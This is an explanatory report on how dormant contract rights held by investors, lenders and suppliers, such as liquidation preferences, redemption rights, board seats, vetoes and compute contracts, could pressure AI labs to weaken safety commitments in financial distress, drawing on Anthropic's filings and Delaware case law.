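# Investor, lender and supplier rights that could override AI labs' safety commitments in financial distress

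## How an unused contract right can reach a safety decision

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, publish safety pledges, which are promises about how they will test, secure, delay or restrict those models. The same labs raise money and buy computing power under contracts, some of which give an investor, lender, supplier or partner a dormant right, meaning a power that its holder has not used or cannot use until a stated event (the trigger) occurs. A trigger can be a missed revenue target, an unpaid bill or a sale of the company. Triggers matter most in financial distress, when a company cannot meet its obligations as they fall due, or soon will be unable to without new money or new terms. A lab may make its pledges in good faith when it has plenty of cash, and later have to keep them while the holders of dormant rights are deciding whether to use them.

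### A six-month delay

Suppose a lab has finished training a model, and its safety staff want six more months of testing before anyone outside the lab can use it. Revenue has fallen for two quarters, customers expect the model, and the lab has already reserved the computing capacity to run it. If the chief executive decides to wait, who can overrule that decision?

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is the best-documented case, because it filed its governance documents and many of its contracts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it listed its shares. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports that under the company's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment, and the development or release plan based on it,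 is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to risks that other companies' systems already pose, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of financially disinterested trustees who elect most of the board, must also approve the written risk report. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an earlier version of the policy required these extra approvals if the decision rested even partly on that comparison.

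These extra approvals apply to a decision to proceed. Sharma describes none for a decision to wait, so any objection to the six months would have to come from outside the safety policy. The board can overrule or dismiss a chief executive, as it can at any corporation. Shareholders cannot order a release, though they can elect directors, vote on certain large transactions and sue. At Anthropic they have limited say over directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust elects a majority of the board, and a company owned by the founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on the remaining seats. The directors also have some legal protection if they wait, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects.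 Lenders and suppliers have no vote on the decision, and any influence they have comes from their contracts.

That influence can still be large, because a delay costs money every month. Sharma suggests that before the board approves any launch, a lab's finance chief should model a 90-day delay and work out which computing bills continue, what the lab owes its customers and what happens to its cash. The delay assumed here is six months, about twice as long. According to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, Anthropic has a contract with SpaceX for access to two computing clusters at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Over six months, that contract alone would cost Anthropic $7.5 billion. Either side can leave on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could pay less, but it would lose the capacity.

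Anthropic has accepted at least one related delay. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), the company held up the first stage of training a new model for more than a month while it strengthened its safeguards against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It could afford the delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its cash at about $131 billion, against roughly $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power in future years. The delay is some evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for security, but it shows very little about what the company would do with a finished model if revenue were falling and a lender were pressing it. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect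 revenue growth. Mowshowitz read the document as playing down how much the company would really give up for safety.

### The documents that carry the rights

Common stock is an ownership share in a company. It gives its holder a claim on whatever remains after the company has paid everyone else, and usually a vote. Investors in private companies usually buy preferred stock, which has rights that common stock lacks, such as payment before common holders when someone buys the company.

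*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon and Google, which both supply Anthropic with computing power, own nonvoting shares in the company, with ownership capped at 12 percent for Amazon and 14.99 percent for Google. Nonvoting shares of this class generally become voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so a sale would activate a small voting right that had been dormant.

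Most of the relevant rights appear in five kinds of document. The table gives the usual position under US law and practice, but individual agreements vary.

| Document | What it fixes | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, the founding document that a company files with its home state | The rights of each class of stock | Shareholders and the company, in court | The board together with a shareholder vote, often with a separate vote of the class affected |
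| Investor agreement | Further rights for named investors, such as information or a board seat | The investors who signed, and the company | The company and an agreed share of those investors |
| Loan, including a convertible note (a loan that can turn into shares) | Repayment, interest, and promises the borrower must keep meanwhile | The lender | Borrower and lender together |
| Compute contract | Price, capacity, length, minimum payments and grounds for leaving | Supplier and customer | Both together |
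| Published safety policy | How the lab will test, secure, delay or restrict models | Mostly the lab itself, and regulators where a statute gives them the power | The lab alone |

The safety policy in the bottom row is the weak one because a lab that finds it too expensive can rewrite it after an internal process. To change a compute contract, the lab has to ask the supplier, who will want something in return. When money runs short and a lab cannot honour both, the safety policy is therefore easier to change, even though it is the document that protects the public.

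Anthropic's policy shows how freely a lab can revise its safety commitments. The company describes the policy as voluntary and has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for meeting legal requirements. The first version dates from September 2023, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, ten weeks after version 3.2. Under the first version, changes needed the board's approval after consultation with the trust, so the chief executive could not make them alone. Some revisions tighten the rules. In version 3.2, for example, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside review of its risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. But a lab can also loosen its policy by its own decision.

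Vague wording in safety policies adds to the imbalance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps such as pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. A lender would be unlikely to accept repayment terms worded this way. The scores measure what companies wrote down, which can differ from what they do.

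Few people may be able to enforce even a binding document. Sharma gives the example of the agreement that governs Anthropic's trust. An outside shareholder, or a group of them, can sue to enforce it only after holding at least 10 percent of a defined pool of voting shares for a year, and must keep at least that share throughout the lawsuit. The trustees, the company and the founders' company have their own enforcement rights, and everyone else has to rely on one of these parties to act.

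### Four routes from a right to a release

A dormant right can affect the six-month delay in four ways.

The holder of an unused contract right may be able to replace the people who make safety decisions. An investor with enough votes, or a contractual claim to board seats, could install new directors, who could then appoint a chief executive willing to release a model that the previous one had held back on the same test results. This need not break the safety policy, because the policy leaves the judgement to whoever is chief executive. At Anthropic, the founders and the trust stand in the way, although Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

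Other rights only let their holder demand cash. A lender can call in a loan early, or an investor can require the lab to buy back the investor's shares. The lab may meet the demand by borrowing elsewhere, selling shares or cutting staff. If those options have run out, the finished model is the asset most likely to bring in revenue quickly, and the case for releasing it strengthens with each payment date.

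A third group of rights lets a partner withhold money or computing power that the lab was counting on. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Under a condition like that, a lab that delays a model for safety reasons can miss its targets and lose the funding, leaving it with less cash to continue the delay. If SpaceX used its right to leave on 90 days' notice, the lab would lose computing capacity and might be unable to serve its existing customers, let alone keep testing a new model.

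Finally, a partner may have a licence to use the model itself. Even if the lab's executives, board and trustees all agree to delay release, the partner can still offer the model, or a product built on it, to users if the licence covers unreleased models and the partner has a working copy.

One company can hold several kinds of rights over a lab. Amazon is a shareholder in Anthropic and has lent it money, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business through April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Cloud marketplaces, online stores where cloud companies resell software, brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. A lab in a dispute with such a partner over one contract has to consider its other contracts with that partner, even if the partner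 doesn't mention them.

### Override, replacement and pressure

Some of these effects are stronger than others, because they differ in what happens if the lab's directors refuse to release the model.

A legal override leaves a lab no lawful way to refuse, because an agreement or court order obliges it to hand over or release the model, or entitles someone else to do so. Contracts seldom require a release, because investors and lenders bargain for money, information and votes, and have little reason to specify the launch date of a product that does not yet exist. Even where a lab has promised to deliver a model, courts more often award damages than order delivery, so the lab may be able to refuse and pay damages. A partner's licence comes closest to a true override, since the partner can act without a court or the lab's help.

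Replacing the directors makes their earlier refusal irrelevant. The law still leaves the lab free to delay, and its new leaders have the same discretion and duties as the old ones, but they may judge risk differently. They can also rewrite the safety policy through the same process that produced it.

Economic pressure makes the delay more expensive but leaves the same people in charge and free to decide. Directors can refuse to give in to it, which is easy if the lab has enough cash or a patient lender. Pressure is also the hardest of the three effects to observe. A court order or a new board leaves a public trace, but if an executive shortens a testing period because a loan payment is due in March, the only record may be a launch date and an explanation that the tests went well.

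Most of the rights in AI labs' contracts work by replacement or by pressure, so a lawyer could read every agreement, correctly report that none of them overrides the safety policy, and still miss most of the danger. It is just as easy to overestimate the danger from a large claim. We can infer little about how a right to demand $10 billion would affect a safety decision until we know how much cash the lab has and who else would lend to it.

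### Five questions for any clause

The same questions help to sort a serious right from a harmless one.

1. Who holds it? A supplier that also owns shares may want the lab to survive and prosper. A fund that bought the lab's debt cheaply may want repayment and nothing else. Many rights can also change hands.
2. What triggers it? Some triggers are within the lab's control, such as a decision to sell the company. Others, like a revenue target, can follow from the safety delay itself.
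3. What does it compel? The answer may be a payment, a vote, a transfer of technology or only a meeting. This question separates an override from pressure.
4. Who can waive it? One friendly lender can agree to wait. Where a clause needs the consent of many holders, a minority who refuse can block a rescue that the rest would accept.
5. Does it survive a stock market listing? Investors in a private company commonly give up preferred stock and the vetoes attached to it when the company goes public. Loans, leases and compute contracts usually continue.

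The fifth question has practical importance for Anthropic, which raised a record $81.3 billion and then began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Amazon's loan facility for Anthropic, which Cape Fear Advisors found in Amazon's most recent quarterly report (*Anthropic, Adding It Up*), illustrates these questions. The trigger is unusual because the credit becomes available as Amazon meets milestones for delivering computing capacity. If Amazon fell behind, Anthropic would be short of both computing capacity and credit. The facility compels lending, so it could affect a safety decision only through pressure. Amazon could presumably waive the milestones. The facility expires thirty months after the listing, around May 2029.

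### Limits of the public record

Anthropic's filing is unusually informative for a young company. Rijo counted 33 exhibits, including five charter and bylaw documents, an investors' rights agreement, five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, a credit agreement and a chip lease. An outsider can use them to establish that a right exists, who holds it and, often, what kind of event triggers it.

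Anthropic has blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements under an SEC rule that lets a company omit terms that are not material and that it treats as private or confidential. The omissions include several of the prices at which debt converts into shares, the units of capacity tied to Amazon's funding and the revenue targets tied to Google's. Outsiders can see that some of Google's money may depend on revenue, but not how far revenue would have to fall to affect it, which is the figure they would most need to assess the six-month delay.

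Other agreements are missing from the filing altogether. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with everything its partners filed with the SEC in 2026 and identified eighteen relationships. Both sides named each other in four of them, only Anthropic named its partner in eight, only the partner named Anthropic in four, and neither named the other in two. For instance, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai but doesn't name it in the prospectus. A deal with another supplier, CoreWeave, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, appears in CoreWeave's press release and investor materials but not in either company's SEC filings. A separate entity that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic owes about $35 billion, and Cape Fear Advisors had to assemble the details from four other companies' filings. A lender to that entity may have rights over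 chips that Anthropic needs without having signed a contract with Anthropic.

The known terms of OpenAI's contracts come mostly from its partners' filings, its own announcements and press reports. A reporter who has seen a contract usually gives the headline sum and the most striking condition, but leaves out the definitions, exceptions and waiver clauses that determine whether a right would take effect. The lack of any report of a right is therefore only weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

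## Liquidation preferences and redemption rights

Preferred stock can give its holder two rights to payment. A liquidation preference entitles the holder to a fixed sum before common shareholders in a sale or winding-up of the company. A redemption right lets the holder make the company buy back its shares at a set price after a set date or event. Neither right includes a vote on releasing a model, so both act through economic pressure. The preference affects which outcomes an investor hopes for, and the redemption right sets a date by which the company needs cash. Both rank behind creditors' claims.

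Companies normally put liquidation preferences and redemption rights in their charters, as in the US National Venture Capital Association's model *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*. A preference in the charter lasts until shareholders amend the charter or the shares convert into common stock.

### How a preference divides a sale price

Most venture investors hold a non-participating preference, which gives them a choice when someone buys the company. They can take their preference, L, from the sale price, V. If V is less than L, they take all of V. Alternatively, they can convert their shares into common stock and take their percentage, s, of V. Converting pays better once V exceeds L/s.

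Suppose investors put $20 billion into a lab for 20 percent of its shares, with a preference equal to what they paid (a "1x" preference). Converting to common shares pays them more than the preference only if the lab sells for over $100 billion, the price at which 20 percent is worth $20 billion. If the lab sells for $15 billion, the preferred holders take all of it and the common holders get nothing. At $60 billion, the preferred holders take their $20 billion, since 20 percent of the price would be only $12 billion. At $150 billion, they convert and receive $30 billion.

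The $100 billion threshold is also the valuation at which the investor bought in, because $20 billion bought a fifth of the lab. Any 1x preference that doesn't grow over time likewise pays off only if the company sells for less than the valuation at which the investor bought in, so it is worth little while the company is growing.

Investors with more bargaining power can get stronger terms. A multiple preference promises two or three times the original investment. A participating preference pays L first and then gives the holder a share of what remains, with no need to choose. For the same $20 billion investment, the payouts to preferred holders in billions of dollars would be:

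| Sale price | 1x non-participating | 2x non-participating | 1x participating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 60 | 20 | 40 | 28 |
| 150 | 30 | 40 | 46 |

Seniority determines which preferred holders get paid first. If the same lab later raised another $10 billion and then sold for $15 billion, new investors who ranked senior would recover their $10 billion and the earlier investors would get $5 billion. If all the preferred stock ranked equally, the two groups would share in proportion to their claims, so the new investors would get $5 billion and the earlier ones $10 billion. A lab in distress may have to offer seniority to attract any money.

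A preference can also grow if unpaid dividends are added to it. In *SV Investment Partners, LLC v. ThoughtWorks, Inc.*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2010) described a participating preference with a 9 percent cumulative dividend, compounded twice a year. On a $20 billion investment, this dividend would add $900 million to the preference during a six-month safety delay, while a non-cumulative dividend would add nothing.

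### Caution, recklessness and who holds the shares

A liquidation preference makes preferred and common holders value the same gamble differently. Suppose the lab in the example can either sell for a guaranteed $25 billion or release a risky model. The release has a 10 percent chance of making the lab worth $150 billion, and otherwise leaves it worth $5 billion.

The preferred holders would receive $20 billion from the sale. They can expect $7.5 billion from the release, based on a 10% chance of $30 billion and a 90% chance of $5 billion. The common holders would receive $5 billion from the sale but can expect $12 billion from the release, because they get $120 billion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The release is worse for shareholders as a whole, with an expected value of $19.5 billion against $25 billion from the sale. Common holders gain from it only because the preferred holders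 bear most of the loss if it fails.

In a typical start-up, founders and employees make the safety decisions and hold much of the common stock. A large preference in a struggling lab can therefore make investors cautious and founders reckless. But when waiting is the riskier choice financially, investors have reason to favor release and founders have reason to favor more testing. Suppose that releasing a model now would secure a sale of the lab at $25 billion, while six more months of testing would leave the lab worth either $60 billion or $5 billion, with equal chances. With a $20 billion preference, preferred holders get $20 billion if the lab releases now and can expect $12.5 billion if it waits. Common holders get $5 billion from an immediate release and can expect $20 billion from the delay.

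A preference can therefore help or harm safety, depending on whether the release or the delay is the bigger financial risk and on how close the lab's value is to the preference. If the lab is worth several times L/s, everyone expects to convert and the conflict mostly disappears. Any caution the preference produces is about financial loss, which includes harm to the public only where a lawsuit or lost customers would reduce the lab's value. An investor who prefers the financially safe sale may also be selling to a buyer with a weaker safety policy. Founders may care about more than their payout and refuse a gamble that would favour them financially.

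### Redemption and the money a company actually has

A redemption right could put more direct pressure on a lab than a liquidation preference, because investors can exercise it without a sale of the company. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic's and OpenAI's charters, limits this right, and the leading case shows how much those limits matter.

In April 2000, SV Investment Partners and affiliated funds paid $26.6 million for more than 94 percent of the preferred stock of ThoughtWorks, a software consultancy. Both sides expected the company to go public within a year or two. In case it didn't, the charter let the holders demand redemption in cash after five years, from "any funds legally available therefor". Technology shares then collapsed, and ThoughtWorks abandoned the listing.

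By 2005 the redemption would have cost ThoughtWorks about $43 million. The company's bank approached 45 potential lenders, hoping to raise at least $30 million, but the largest proposal was for $20 million. The investors rejected an offer of $12.8 million for all the preferred stock and demanded full payment. Delaware's specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, ruled in an earlier opinion in the dispute that ThoughtWorks had to redeem immediately with any legally available funds and needed the preferred holders' consent to increase its line of credit.

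From August 2006, the board reviewed the company's finances every quarter with legal and financial advisers and set aside what it believed the company could safely pay. Over sixteen quarters it approved eight redemptions totalling $4.1 million, while the amount the investors claimed rose to $66.9 million.

The investors argued that "funds legally available" meant surplus, which in Delaware law is the amount by which a company's net assets exceed the par value of its stock (a nominal figure set in the charter). Their expert put the surplus at between $68 million and $137 million, enough to cover the full price. Laster rejected the argument, ruling that "funds" meant cash or something the company could readily turn into cash, while surplus was only an accounting figure. A company could have either without the other. Courts had also refused since the nineteenth century to let a company redeem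 shares if the payment would make it insolvent, meaning that it would owe more than its assets were worth or be unable to pay its debts on time. ThoughtWorks did not have the cash and could not borrow it, so the investors lost.

The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the result in a 2011 opinion by Justice Ridgely. The law firm Richards, Layton & Finger writes in *SV Investment Partners, LLC v. ThoughtWorks, Inc* that the court did not decide whether "funds legally available" meant surplus, because it found that the investors had failed to prove their case even under their own definition.

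Other investment funds made a similar argument in *TCV VI v. TradingScreen* (2015). The funds had demanded that a financial software company redeem their preferred stock, but the company said it could safely pay only part of the price. The funds asked the Court of Chancery to rule that the statute's surplus test was the only legal limit on redemption. The court refused because the older rule against payments that would cause insolvency applied alongside the statute, so a company with a surplus on paper could still have a lawful reason not to pay.

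Like ThoughtWorks, a distressed lab would have most of its value in its staff and software, might have revenue that is hard to predict, and could still be appraised at a high value. Under these decisions, an investor could not use that appraisal to get a court order for money the lab didn't have. The board would also have some discretion, and could plausibly count the cost of finishing safety tests as an expense of staying in business, although neither case involved such spending.

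But the protection is limited. ThoughtWorks' charter kept the obligation alive until the company had paid in full, so the investors could keep claiming any spare cash. If a lab with a clause like this released its delayed model, it might owe much of the resulting cash to its investors. One large holder can also block a compromise. In 2010 a lender offered ThoughtWorks $25 million, less expenses, to buy out the preferred stock, provided every holder accepted. SV Investment Partners declined and the offer expired. The right is probably most dangerous to a lab that still has cash but expects to run short, because the lab has good reason to build up a reserve and the insolvency rule does not yet protect it.

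### Selling the business to pay the investors

*Frederick Hsu Living Trust v. ODN Holding* (2017) concerned a company accused of building up cash for redemptions at the expense of its business. Oak Hill, a private equity firm, had bought preferred stock in the internet company in 2008, with a right to redemption from 2013, and later gained control of the company's shareholder votes. A trust belonging to one of the founders alleged that the board then gave up on growth, sold lines of business and saved the proceeds to redeem Oak Hill's shares. The board had also approved bonuses for managers that depended on raising money for redemptions.

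The Court of Chancery allowed the main claims for breach of duty to proceed. It was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it assumed the allegations were true and made no finding that the directors had done wrong. It reasoned that preferred holders get their special rights from a contract, and that directors owe their duties to the company for the long-term benefit of the shareholders who receive whatever is left after contractual claims are paid. A redemption right does not release directors from that duty, and they may even consider breaking the contract and paying damages if that would leave the company better off. On the facts alleged, the directors had sacrificed the company's value to raise money for one investor before any payment was due.

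If a lab rushed out a model to fund a redemption, its common shareholders might make a similar claim, but they would have to show that the early release reduced the company's value. Under this reasoning, they would have little basis for a claim if the release endangered the public but made money. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also cite its public purpose, but the ODN decision did not involve one.

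Directors are in a stronger legal position when the common stock is already worthless. *In re Trados* (2013) concerned the 2005 sale of a translation software company for $60 million. Trados had venture investors on its board and preferred stock with a total preference of $57.9 million. The board had promised managers a share of the proceeds to encourage them to support a sale. The managers received $7.8 million, the preferred holders $52.2 million and the common holders nothing. Without the managers' payment, the common holders would have received $2.1 million.

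A common shareholder sued. Most of the directors had a personal interest in the sale or close ties to the investors, so the court required them to prove that the sale was entirely fair. It found that they had made no real effort to protect the common shareholders, but it still ruled for the directors. The company was not growing fast enough to overtake a preference that increased with unpaid dividends, so the common stock had no value before the sale, and zero was a fair price for it.

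A sale on these terms could threaten a safety pledge more than an early release would, because it puts a new owner in charge of the safety policy. Payments to managers can also win over the people most likely to object. In Trados, the court judged fairness by how the board had treated the common shareholders and what their shares were worth. A buyer's plans for testing models would be relevant to a public benefit corporation's directors, but there is no guidance in Trados on how much weight to give those plans.

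### How firmly investors hold to their preferences

Investors sometimes accept less than the formula entitles them to. Brian Broughman and Jesse Fried studied this in *Renegotiation of Cash Flow Rights in the Sale of VC-Backed Firms* (2010), using hand-collected data on 50 Silicon Valley companies sold in 2003 and 2004. In 11 of the sales, common holders received money that the contracts had assigned to the preferred holders, though the amounts were usually small.

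Investors were more likely to make concessions where common shareholders could obstruct the sale. For example, California law gives common shareholders a separate vote on a merger, which Delaware law generally does not, and companies incorporated in California were more likely to renegotiate. Investors seem to have paid for cooperation only when they needed it. Founders who could block the sale of a distressed lab might therefore be able to bargain for safety conditions as well as money, though they could also take the money and drop their objections. The evidence comes from small companies sold in the years after the dot-com crash, so it is a weak guide to the sale of a lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

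### What Anthropic's preferred stock provided

Before its listing, Anthropic appears to have given investors fairly mild terms. Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a data page from a marketplace for private-company shares, lists the preferred stock from each round as 1x, non-participating and equal in rank, with a 6 percent non-cumulative dividend. Each share could convert into one common share. The page's table has no entry for redemption rights, so it doesn't show whether investors had any. A marketplace's summary is also less reliable than the charter.

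Forge puts the total investment in Anthropic at $118.15 billion and the valuation in its last private round, in May 2026, at $965 billion. On these figures, the preferred holders' combined preferences would have taken the entire sale price only if Anthropic had sold for about an eighth of that valuation or less. A smaller fall could still have divided the investors. If a buyer had paid half the May valuation soon after that round, common holders would have received about $275 a share, by a rough calculation. Investors from earlier rounds had paid at most $259.14 a share, so they would have converted to common stock and shared the common holders' interests. Those who had just paid $589.01 a share would have taken their money back, about $59.5 billion in total. That is roughly twice what they would have received by converting too, and the difference would have come from the other shareholders.

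Some shares in the May round had much lower prices. Forge lists about 93 million at $20.93 each, totaling $1.94 billion. Companies often create a separate series like this when older notes convert into shares at a discount, so that each holder's preference matches what they paid. If those shares had carried the $589.01 preference of the rest of the round, their holders could have claimed almost $55 billion.

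Anthropic's charter also protected preferred holders against dilution, which reduces an investor's percentage of a company when it issues new shares. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that describes the charter after its September 2026 amendment, these protections applied to certain new share issues unless a director elected by the preferred holders had approved them. Such protection usually lets each preferred share convert into more common shares, which raises s in the payout formula and lowers the price at which converting becomes worthwhile.

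### OpenAI's money-back term

OpenAI's October 2024 funding round is a clearer example of a right to get money back, although it involved convertible notes instead of preferred stock. The company raised $6.6 billion while a nonprofit controlled it and a cap limited investors' profits. Reuters and other outlets reported that the investors could reclaim their money or renegotiate the price if OpenAI did not change this structure within two years.

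The trigger was unusual because it concerned the company's governance. OpenAI had adopted its nonprofit control and profit cap to safeguard its mission, and the term attached a financial cost to keeping them unchanged. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, within the deadline, removing the cap but leaving the nonprofit with the power to appoint the company's board. OpenAI had its own reasons to restructure, including its need for much more capital, so it is unclear from the outcome how much the investors' right contributed. Reports on its later funding rounds have focused on amounts and valuations, and offer little basis for calculating how the proceeds of a sale at a low price would be divided.

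### What ends when a company lists its shares

Preferred stock in a venture-backed company normally converts into common stock when the company completes a large enough public offering. The liquidation preference ends at that point, along with any redemption right, protection against dilution, and special votes the preferred stock carried. Under ThoughtWorks' charter, holders could demand redemption only if the company had not completed a qualifying offering within five years. A private lab with such a clause has a reason to list before the deadline, and may want strong revenue to show new investors.

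Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that its offering had closed. The company and some existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion Class A common shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion before costs. That is more than the $81.3 billion reported when trading began because the banks running the sale used their option to buy another 147 million shares. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion of the total. It raised a further $26.0 billion by selling nonvoting Class N common shares at the same price to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an affiliate of the chipmaker TSMC.

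The closing announcement doesn't mention the old preferred stock. But the cover of the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October describes only common stock for the listed company: Classes A and N for investors and business partners, and special voting classes for the trust, the founders and employees. The preferred stock has therefore almost certainly converted. Its holders gave up little of immediate value. According to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), the offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion, so even investors who had bought at the May valuation would have gained more from common stock than from their preference. (The number of shares had grown roughly tenfold since May, which points to a stock split and explains why $83 was a higher price than $589.01.)

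Anthropic's listing has probably removed the conflict between preferred and common holders, along with any redemption deadline in the old charter. If the company's value fell sharply now, its former preferred investors would lose money alongside other common stockholders. The suppliers that bought Class N shares would also have no preference on those shares, though their contracts could still protect them in other ways.

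These rights can return after a company lists, because a listed company can issue new preferred stock if its charter allows. Investors have the most power to demand favourable terms when the company urgently needs money. In September 2008, during the financial crisis, Goldman Sachs sold Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway $5 billion of preferred stock with a 10 percent dividend, along with rights to buy common shares at a fixed price. A lab short of cash might have to accept a multiple preference, seniority or a redemption date that its earlier investors did not have.

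## Board seats, investor vetoes and control of a lab's safety body

Investors in private companies bargain for control as well as money. They can get it through votes, board seats or the power to block certain decisions. An influential economic theory holds that investors should often have more control when the company does badly. At an AI lab, that would give them more control around the time when keeping a safety pledge is hardest.

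### Why control shifts with performance

Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton set out the theory in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (1992). In their model, an entrepreneur with an idea but no money needs an investor. The investor cares only about the financial return, while the entrepreneur also values things the investor can't share, such as running the company or pursuing a mission. They can't write a contract that covers every later decision, so they agree on who will make the decisions it leaves open. They can make control depend on a signal both can observe, such as the company's profits.

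An example with invented numbers illustrates the argument. Suppose a lab is choosing between releasing a model and waiting. The investor receives all the money the lab makes, and the founder values waiting as much as a payment of 30.

| | Money if the lab waits | Founder's own benefit from waiting | Money if the lab releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue is strong | 90 | 30 | 100 |
| Revenue is weak | 10 | 30 | 60 |

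The founder and investor together get more from waiting when revenue is strong (120 against 100) and more from releasing when it is weak (60 against 40). An investor with full control would release in both cases, because the founder has no cash to compensate the investor for the 10 it would lose by waiting when revenue is strong. A founder with full control would wait when revenue is strong. When revenue is weak, the investor would have to pay the founder to release, and a founder who bargained well could get 50, leaving the investor with 10.

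If strong and weak revenue are equally likely, the investor can expect a return of 80 with full control, 50 if the founder has full control, and 75 if the investor takes control only when revenue is weak. Suppose the lab costs 70 to set up. The investor won't fund it under founder control, but will if control shifts when revenue is weak. That arrangement also leads to the best joint decision for the two of them, whether revenue is strong or weak. Ordinary debt works in a similar way, since a lender has little say until the borrower defaults.

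The calculation includes only the interests of the founder and the investor. If a release could harm the public, an arrangement that suits them both gives the investor the decision when the financial case for release is strongest.

In *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (2003), Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg compared the theory with the contracts for 213 investments by 14 venture capital firms in 119 companies. The contracts set claims on profits, board seats, votes and payment in a sale separately, and often made these rights depend on measures of performance. When a company did badly, the venture investors typically gained full control. Founders kept or regained more control as performance improved, and in very successful companies the investors gave up most of their control but kept their claim on the profits. Investors had a majority of board seats in about a quarter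 of cases. In most companies neither investors nor founders had a majority, so outside directors had the deciding votes.

The study covered much smaller companies, mostly in the 1990s. A lab that investors are competing to fund can refuse terms like these, so the study is a better guide to what investors might request once the lab has less bargaining power than they do.

### Vetoes, investor directors and forced sales

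A consent right lets an investor block listed corporate acts. Under the National Venture Capital Association's model charter, a company needs the preferred holders' consent to wind itself up, create shares senior to theirs or borrow more than an agreed sum. A lab short of cash may need to borrow or sell senior shares, and the investor can ask for something in return for consenting, though it can't use the right to order the lab to release a model. ThoughtWorks, for example, needed its preferred holders' consent to increase its line of credit while those holders were demanding payment.

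Investors also often elect a director of their own. That director owes duties to the company and can't lawfully act just for the investor, but sees confidential information and takes part in every discussion. The association's model investors' rights agreement also lists decisions that need this director's approval, such as hiring or dismissing executives and licensing important technology outside the ordinary course of business. The director could therefore stop a board from dismissing a chief executive who had ignored the safety policy. The same veto could also stop a board short of cash from licensing an untested model.

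A drag-along right lets a specified group, often the board and a majority of the preferred holders, require other shareholders who have agreed to it to vote for a sale of the company. Those shareholders usually also waive their right to ask a court to value their shares. The Delaware Supreme Court enforced such a waiver against well-advised common shareholders in *Manti Holdings v. Authentix* (2021). Broughman and Fried's study found that the power to obstruct a sale sometimes won common holders a better deal. Founders bound by a drag-along right would lose much of that power and have little means of holding out for a buyer with a strong safety policy.

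### Veto agreements after a listing

Vetoes attached to preferred stock normally end when the company goes public and the stock converts to common stock. A shareholder can keep similar powers through a separate contract, as Ken Moelis did when his investment bank, Moelis & Company, listed in 2014. The company agreed to get his prior approval for 18 categories of decision, including large borrowings, the annual budget and the appointment or removal of senior officers.

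A pension fund that owned shares in the bank challenged the agreement. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (2024), Vice Chancellor Laster held that the approval rights were invalid. Delaware law puts the board in charge of a company unless the charter says otherwise, and this agreement took so many decisions away from the board that the board was hardly managing the company. He noted that the bank could have given Moelis much the same powers through its charter or through preferred stock.

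Delaware's legislature responded within months with section 122(18) of the state's corporation law, which since August 2024 has allowed a company to sign such agreements with current or prospective shareholders. The company can promise to do or not do specified things, or to get someone's approval first, as long as it receives at least the minimum payment or other benefit that its board sets. The agreement can't conflict with the charter or contain anything that would be unlawful in a charter. Directors keep their usual duties, so shareholders can still challenge their decision to sign. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the *Moelis* ruling because the fund had sued too late, without deciding whether the approval rights were valid.

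Section 122(18) makes it easier for a distressed lab to give up control quickly. A charter amendment normally needs a shareholder vote, but a board can sign a veto agreement without one, and the agreement also binds later boards. Such an agreement could let an investor reject any budget that funds six months of testing without new revenue.

### Anthropic's board before its listing

Anthropic gave its private investors much less control than the contracts in Kaplan and Strömberg's sample typically did. According to loops, its board had seven seats in early October 2026. Common shareholders elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. Holders of voting preferred stock elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) had the other four seats. It had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan to three of them, and the fourth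 had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

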